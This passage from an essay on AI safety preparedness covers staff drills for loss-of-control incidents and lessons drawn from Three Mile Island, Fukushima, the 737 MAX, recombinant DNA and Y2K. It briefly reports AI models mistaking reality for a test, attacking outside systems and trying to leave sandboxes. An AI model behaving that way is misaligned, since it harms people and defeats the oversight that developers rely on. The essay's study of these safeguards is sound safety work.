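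Models can also make the opposite mistake, as Mythos 5 did when it treated a real person as part of the exercise. A developer can't assume that a model is safe if it misbehaves only in simulations, because it may mistake reality for a simulation. Safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as the hold on attachments, work the same way during a test and after release.

### Drills for the people in charge

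Rehearsals with models do not show whether staff will respond well, which has been studied much less. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little research addresses what to do after an AI system begins operating outside human control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends developing comprehensive emergency plans.

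Some organisations hold tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented crisis. *Responding to the Unknown* describes one run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. An exercise like this can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, but it can't show whether an engineer can find the right switch at night.

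AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it, but OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the 27 June alert. A drill could test whether a tired person on call would follow OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

The email agent's developer could run a drill during its trial with 500 users:

1. The organiser tells two managers about the drill and sets up a copy of the system with invented mailboxes.
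2. At nine on Saturday evening, the copy sends an invented medical letter to an address the company controls.
3. Twenty minutes later, someone playing the recipient writes to customer support to ask why the letter arrived.
4. Whoever is on call has to work out what happened, decide whether to withdraw the agent, and do so on the copy.
5. The organiser records when staff noticed the letter, when someone made the decision, and when the last agent stopped.

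At 20 replies a day for each user, the real agent would send about seven replies a minute. If staff took ten minutes to withdraw it, about 70 more replies would go out. If the complaint sat in the support queue until nine on Monday morning, about 15,000 would go out. The company's safety case relied on two drills held during office hours, which could not have revealed this delay.

The organiser should not warn the person on call about a drill, because a warning would make it impossible to measure how long they take to notice a problem. But staff who get used to drills may dismiss a real alarm as another drill, much as Mythos 5 treated a real person as part of a test. Staff should therefore treat every alarm as real until one of the two managers confirms that it is a drill.

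## What older industries show about designing ahead

If the email agent's developer runs its drills, keeps the hold on attachments working, and never leaks a letter, its managers cannot tell whether the safeguards prevented a disaster or none was coming. The title of Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) quotes someone they interviewed about improving how companies work. According to *Superstitious Learning*, in The Systems Thinker, companies tend to reward people who resolve crises rather than those who prevent them.

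Some comparisons can still give evidence:

- Similar sites with different preparation: if the same shock hits two plants and only one had prepared, the difference in damage suggests what the preparation achieved.
- Predictions written down before the event: these show what an organisation could have known at the time.
- Staggered introduction: an organisation that brings in a safeguard at some sites before others can compare them in the meantime.

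For example, the developer might switch on the hold for only half of its 500 trial users in the first month. Suppose five letters leak that month, all from users without the hold. If the hold made no difference, each leak would be equally likely to come from either half, and the chance of this result would be:

(1/2)^5 ≈ 0.03

That is fairly good evidence that the hold works. But the method depends on having failures to count, and with a disaster that happens once in 50 years, both halves would almost certainly show zero.

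### Three Mile Island

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its core has to stay under water. American engineers long concentrated on the most dramatic way to lose that water, the sudden break of a huge pipe. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, describes a belief that if a plant could survive such a break, smaller leaks needed little analysis. But small leaks need a different defence. Automatic equipment has to deal with a large break because people have no time to act, whereas a small leak develops slowly and the outcome may depend on whether the operators understand what is happening.

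A government study challenged this priority in 1975. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American nuclear regulator (the NRC), Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine, a government official, directed the three-year project. Their team used fault trees to estimate the probability of a meltdown and found that small leaks and operator error contributed significantly to the risk. The study's summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. After heavy criticism, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

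A milder form of the Three Mile Island accident had already happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve there opened to release pressure and stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, says in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly as the one at Three Mile Island later did. Operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling, but the core survived because the circumstances were lucky.

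A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, saw the danger and wrote a memo 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident urging the company to send operators clear instructions, but none went out. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, valves of this type had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers. When an engineer at another electricity company raised a similar concern in April 1978, Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer.

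One of the nine cases may have been at Three Mile Island itself, where a relief valve stuck open a year before the accident. In response, the plant installed an indicator light, but it showed only that the control room had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. On 28 March 1979 the valve stuck open again, and the light led the operators to believe it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

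The 1975 study had not predicted this exact sequence. According to the NRC's history of the study, it examined a different reactor design and did not include operators turning off pumps they needed because they had misread an instrument. But the study had correctly identified small leaks as a route to core damage and correctly predicted that the containment building would hold in most of the radioactive material.

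The commission blamed a lack of "closure," meaning that people raised safety issues and sometimes studied them, but nobody carried them through to a decision. OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June 2026 had the same flaw.

### Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami about 13 metres high into two nuclear plants, Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi. Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down, while all three at Onagawa, which was closer to the epicentre, shut down safely.

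The wave also reached two other plants. The table draws on *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) and *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (National Research Council, 2014).

| Plant | Highest wave officially expected | Wave in 2011 | Height of main site | Emergency generators lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | 13 m | 14.8 m | 2 of 8 |
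| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 m | 13 m | 10 to 13 m | 12 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 m | 9 m | 12 m | 9 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 m | 5 m | 8 m | 1 of 3 |

At the two plants where the wave stayed within the estimate, 3 of 11 generators failed. At the other two, both run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), 21 of 25 failed. Outside electricity mattered too. Fukushima Daiichi lost all six of its power lines, while Onagawa kept one of its five. Fukushima Daini also kept one, which gave its workers time to replace damaged pumps and lay nearly nine kilometres of temporary cable. But an outside line was not essential if the generators worked, since Tokai Daini lost every line and still shut down safely on its remaining generators.

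Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the height of the Onagawa site. In the popular version, Yanosuke Hirai, a vice president of Tohoku Electric, fought almost alone for 14.8 metres while colleagues thought 12 would do. *‘Sense of duty’ prevented another Fukushima nuclear disaster* retells this story from a Japanese newspaper, though it mistakes the height of the ground for that of a breakwater. *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (Sasagawa and Hirata, 2012) gives the company's version. Old records and interviews suggested waves of about three metres, but a committee of nine experts warned that an earthquake further south, like those of 869 and 1611, could produce higher waves. The committee advised that a site height of about 15 metres would be enough, which the company had also thought most suitable. Hirai may well have pushed for this inside the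 company, but the written account shows that others supported a high site.

Meshkati and Ryu (2014) report in *Onagawa* that TEPCO, by contrast, removed 25 metres from a 35-metre natural seawall at Fukushima Daiichi in 1967, to save money and make it easier to bring in equipment. The reactor buildings still stood at more than three times the height of the 3.1-metre wave TEPCO then expected. The seawater cooling pumps were much lower, at four metres.

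Both companies revised their estimates as the science improved. Tohoku Electric increased its estimate to 9.1 metres in the 1980s, after its staff searched for physical traces of the tsunami of 869, and to 13.6 metres in 2002. TEPCO increased its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009, and raised some of its pumps in response.

In 2008, TEPCO made a trial calculation based on a government research body's conclusion that a large earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench. It showed water reaching 15.7 metres on part of the Fukushima Daiichi site. The flood in 2011 reached 15.5 metres. TEPCO took no precautions in response to the calculation. It told the National Research Council's committee that there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, that official bodies did not expect one, and that the model needed more study. A review of the methods would have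 taken until about 2012.

Protecting the whole site might have required a new harbour wall, but the committee lists cheaper measures, such as sealing building entrances and putting backup equipment on higher ground. These measures might not have prevented the meltdowns, though they could have reduced the flooding and given operators more time.

TEPCO was quicker to act on an event that had already happened. After an earthquake in 2007 affected another of its plants, the company gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire system that could also pump water into the reactors, and both helped during the 2011 accident.

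Onagawa's success was also narrower than it looks. The ground there sank by about a metre during the earthquake, leaving it less than a metre above the recorded wave. Yokoyama, Nakagawa and Kanno (2024), in *Tsunami PRA for Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant Unit 2*, report that Tohoku Electric has since raised the height of the wave it plans for to 23.1 metres and built a 29-metre wall. A wave of that planned height would reach more than eight metres above the site's original ground level.

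### The Boeing 737 MAX

A company can also analyse the right hazard and get the answer wrong. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier models and made it unstable in some critical situations, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019 the software activated when it should not have, and two airliners crashed, killing everyone on board.

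Boeing's hazard assessment covered unintended operation of MCAS and assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined that assumption after the crashes. The pilots had faced several alarms at once and did not react as Boeing and the FAA had expected. Aerospace America notes that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to these alarms together. The FAA's guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions, but the NTSB found that it gave no clear direction on how to do so.

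An estimate of crash risk can depend heavily on one assumption. Suppose the software goes wrong once in a million flight hours and pilots mishandle the failure once in 1,000 times. The aircraft would crash once in a billion hours, right at the FAA's limit. If pilots actually mishandle the failure half the time, an aircraft with the same software and sensors would crash once in two million hours, which is 500 times as often.

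Boeing's redesign relied less on the pilots. MCAS would compare two sensors that measure the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air, and it could not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more (Air101, 2019). After acting once, it could not act again until the problem had gone away completely. Engineers could have included both safeguards from the start without predicting which sensor would fail.

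The email agent's hold on attachments likewise depends on users noticing a wrong address. The developer should test whether they do when they are also dealing with a full inbox and a ringing phone.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists took precautions against altered bacteria before any known accident. In 1973, scientists at a conference discussed new ways of joining DNA from different organisms, and two of the organisers wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences. *The DNA Dilemma*, published in Invention & Technology, quotes their warning that the joined molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". The academy asked Paul Berg, a biochemist who worked on the technique, to lead a study group.

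In July 1974 the group published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to stop certain experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says everyone observed it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines.

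No epidemic followed, but this alone does not show that the rules prevented one. Better evidence came when the rules were later relaxed. Laboratories dropped most of the containment and did far more experiments, but accidents did not become more common, which suggests that the original danger was smaller than many scientists had feared.

Nobody knew this in 1974, so the precautions weren't necessarily a mistake. They delayed some research and brought political trouble. According to Distillations, when Berg was asked in 1977 whether he regretted raising the alarm, he said it had been right at the time but he didn't know whether he would do it again. But researchers could reverse the precautions, and later did. If they had waited for an accident and the fears had been correct, the harm might have been irreversible.

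### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat the year 2000 as 1900. Engineers knew the fault and the exact date most of the trouble would start. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparing at about $300 billion. When the date came, there were only minor problems.

The economist Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent specifically on the Y2K problem was wasted, although the work prevented some fairly minor failures and had some side benefits. His best evidence is that countries that had done little to prepare had little more trouble than the United States or Britain. Many experts had expected disaster in those countries. Governments had warned travellers to avoid Italy and Russia, and some embassies had sent staff home. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's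 bite wasn't worse*, a press article copied by the Cult Education Institute, quotes a Morgan Stanley manager who had worked on the preparations and had expected "some significant blowouts".

But the countries were not independent of one another. The Conversation's article, republished by Down To Earth, says that companies shared their software repairs, so people who had done nothing also benefited. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping with failures. Both points weaken the comparison. They explain less well why small businesses and schools in rich countries also did fine, though these often used standard software that somebody else had repaired.

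A forecast made before the date gives a second test. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, reports that the research company Gartner expected about 30 percent of failures to occur before 2000, because programs often calculate future dates. As 1999 went on, nobody reported a serious incident. If such incidents occur independently, seeing none is compatible at the 95 percent level with an expected number of up to about three, by the same reasoning as for the email agent's clean test replies. If three is 30 percent of the total, the total is:

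3 / 0.3 = 10

That would leave about seven serious failures still to come, far short of the disaster many people feared. The estimate depends on the accuracy of Gartner's figure, and it would be too low if many systems failed together at midnight. It also includes the benefit of repairs finished by 1999, so it supports Quiggin's case against the last rush of spending better than his case against the whole effort.

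Quiggin's alternative was to "fix on failure", repairing each program when it broke. That would have been reasonable for a school's payroll, which staff could correct by hand, but a bank could not as easily have repaired millions of accounts while customers were trying to use them. The most likely explanation for the quiet outcome is therefore that the important repairs worked and many organisations also paid for repairs that could have waited.

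### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Did anyone foresee the failure? | Did the design change beforehand? | What decided the matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island | Yes, in a study and an engineer's memo | No | Nobody had to act on the memo |
| Onagawa | Partly: experts warned of a higher wave | Yes | The company chose high ground before construction |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Yes, in a trial calculation | Not enough | The company waited for more studies |
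| 737 MAX | Yes, with a wrong assumption | No | Nobody tested pilots with all the alarms |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists feared it, but it never happened | Yes | Researchers agreed to pause, then tested their fears |
| Year 2000 problem | Yes, with its date | Yes, in many systems | A fixed deadline forced a decision |

In every case, someone had at least partly foreseen the danger, so foresight alone does not explain why some efforts succeeded and others failed. At Onagawa and Asilomar, people with the power to act did so while the evidence was still uncertain, whereas those in the same position at Fukushima Daiichi treated uncertainty as a reason to wait.

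Timing also helped Tohoku Electric, which could choose high ground fairly easily before it had built anything, whereas TEPCO in 2008 would have had to alter a working plant. The obstacle at Three Mile Island was different. Clearer instructions would have taken little work at any time, but the engineer who wanted them could only write a memo.

Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX also both relied on people as a safeguard that nobody had properly tested. An NRC director told the Three Mile Island commission that engineers had thought of the operator as "a force for good" who could only improve matters. In both cases, the operators or pilots had to understand a confusing situation quickly, with faulty or incomplete information.

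### Hindsight and famous cases

These cases are famous because of how they ended, and their outcomes make some decisions look wiser than they were. If the wave at Onagawa had been 16 metres high, people might now cite the expert committee as an example of complacency. If it had been five metres high everywhere, hardly anyone outside the industry would have heard of Hirai, and Tohoku Electric's decision to build on high ground might look like a waste of money.

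The danger was also less obvious before 2011 than it is now. An official map from 2005 put the largest likely earthquakes off Fukushima and the neighbouring prefecture at magnitude 7.7 to 8.0. Some scientists had argued that a magnitude 9 earthquake could happen at any boundary where one plate of the earth's crust slides under another, but TEPCO had experts who disagreed. Nobody has counted how many equally serious warnings about other plants never came true, so we can't tell from these cases what share of such warnings deserve action.

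One way to reduce hindsight is to compare the cost of acting with the cost of being wrong, using only what people knew then. Suppose it would have cost Babcock & Wilcox $100,000 to send clear instructions to every plant. The commission estimated the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $2 billion. Even at the lower figure, sending the instructions would have been worthwhile if they had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing such an accident:

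$100,000 / $1,000,000,000 = 1/10,000

The company did not know in 1978 what the final bill would be, but it knew that a damaged reactor would be extremely expensive. By this standard, it should have acted even if most such memos were false alarms. The same reasoning supports sealing doors at Fukushima Daiichi more clearly than it supports building a new harbour wall. It does not justify acting on every warning at any cost, which Wildavsky and Quiggin would object to.

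### How far the lessons carry to AI

A nuclear plant or an airliner may keep much the same design for decades. Tohoku Electric could revise its tsunami estimate over 40 years while the ground level at its plant stayed the same. A developer may replace a frontier AI model after only months, and a safety margin that was generous for one model may be too small for the next. The email agent's developer can get some of the same stability by putting safeguards in the mail server, which does not change with the model.

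Engineers also had physics to work with. TEPCO could calculate how far water would run up a slope, and its trial figure was almost exactly right. AI developers have no comparable equation for predicting how hard a model will try to leave a sandbox. But nuclear engineers had less of this advantage when their industry was young. When TEPCO began building Fukushima Daiichi, scientists were only beginning to accept the theory of plate tectonics, which explains why such earthquakes happen. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had to estimate the chance of a meltdown from very little data, and AI developers are closer to that situation than to a nuclear engineer's today.

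Regulators were already in place in the three older-industry cases that ended in disaster or serious damage. The NRC had failed to act on warnings about small leaks, the FAA had accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots, and Synolakis and Kânoğlu found serious weaknesses in Japan's nuclear regulation. A regulator therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a warning, but it can require a company to answer a warning before an accident and can force a whole industry to change afterward. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to answer warnings.

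The largest difference for the people who receive a warning is how long they have to act on it. Babcock & Wilcox had 13 months to act on its engineer's memo, and TEPCO had about three years after its trial calculation. OpenAI had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the attack on Hugging Face. A company that needs several months to study a warning can't act in time if it has only two weeks, which is another reason to set stopping rules before a test begins.
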